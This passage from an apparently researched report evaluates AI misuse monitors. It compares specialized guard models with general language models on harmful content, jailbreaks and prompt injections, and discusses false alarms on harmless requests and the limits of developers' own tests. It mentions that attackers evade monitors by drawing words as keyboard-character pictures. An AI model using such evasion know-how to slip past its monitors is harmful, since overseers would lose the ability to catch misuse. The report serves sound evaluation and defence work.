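| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 69.2% | – |

On ordinary content moderation, the best specialized systems were as accurate as the best general models and usually faster. Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per answer and GPT-5.2 took 1.12. At the measured prices, checking a million answers would cost about $950 with GPT-5.2 and $86 with Qwen3Guard, or $11 if Qwen3Guard processed them in batches. But gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper general model, was nearly as accurate and would cost $107.

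On jailbreaks, the general models were more useful than the specialized detectors, even though their median delay was up to 37 times as long. The specialized detectors had a median false alarm rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the general models, and tended to flag harmless requests in a jailbreak's format, much as summary matching did without a judge.

Whether those alarms count as mistakes depends on the operator. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that ordinary users don't write jailbreaks, so blocking harmless ones does little damage. The researchers replied that people also use elaborate prompts for fiction and other legitimate purposes. They also guessed that using a cheaper model to monitor a stronger one would add about 10% to costs, but they hadn't tested this.

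General models may have done poorly on prompt injections partly because Waibl and colleagues asked them to look for harm, and an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. They also did poorly when an attacker drew words as pictures made of keyboard characters, with a median detection rate of 10.1%, compared with 43.1% for specialized models. Researchers had described this trick years earlier, so a second judge can miss known methods as well as new ones.

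### What developers' own tests cover

Public reports give only a partial view of the monitors that AI companies use. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't test the in-house systems of companies such as Anthropic, and they found no general public evaluation of them. Anthropic has described one approach, constitutional classifiers, in which language models generate training examples from written rules. Mariaccia and colleagues note that Anthropic's internal tests had strong results, but outsiders lacked the access needed to check them.

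The tests that companies publish mostly use cases that someone constructed or had already identified. TikTok measured its system on known trends, and WhyLabs illustrated LangKit's score with three prompts but reported no measured miss rate. Peng and colleagues, who include Anthropic researchers, used six existing jailbreak strategies and chose which variants of each would count as unseen. Such tests help compare defenses and find weaknesses, but their results apply only to cases like those tested.

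For example, suppose a monitor catches all 300 harmful cases in a test. If its true miss rate on such cases is $p$, the chance of catching all 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of cases drawn in the same way. With 3,000 cases and no misses, the limit would be 0.1%. Neither limit applies to kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the test.

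Constructed test cases can also carry traces of how they were made. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught 97% of harmful content, suspiciously more than its competitors. A related Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After the researchers had another model reword those prompts, its detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024), the original proposal for the series, recommends separate tests for established and newly emerging failures. It argues that nobody can fully define in advance what a monitor should catch, because people discover new failures only after a system is in use. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes one way to approximate a test for emerging failures, which is to try a safeguard on types of jailbreak published after the safeguard's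 release.

Researchers could test a similarity monitor the same way, by freezing its library on a set date and using only attacks discovered later. The monitor's builders couldn't have stored those attacks, so the test would be fairer than one that uses variants written for it. It would still include only attacks that someone noticed and reported, which may be easier to detect than those nobody noticed.
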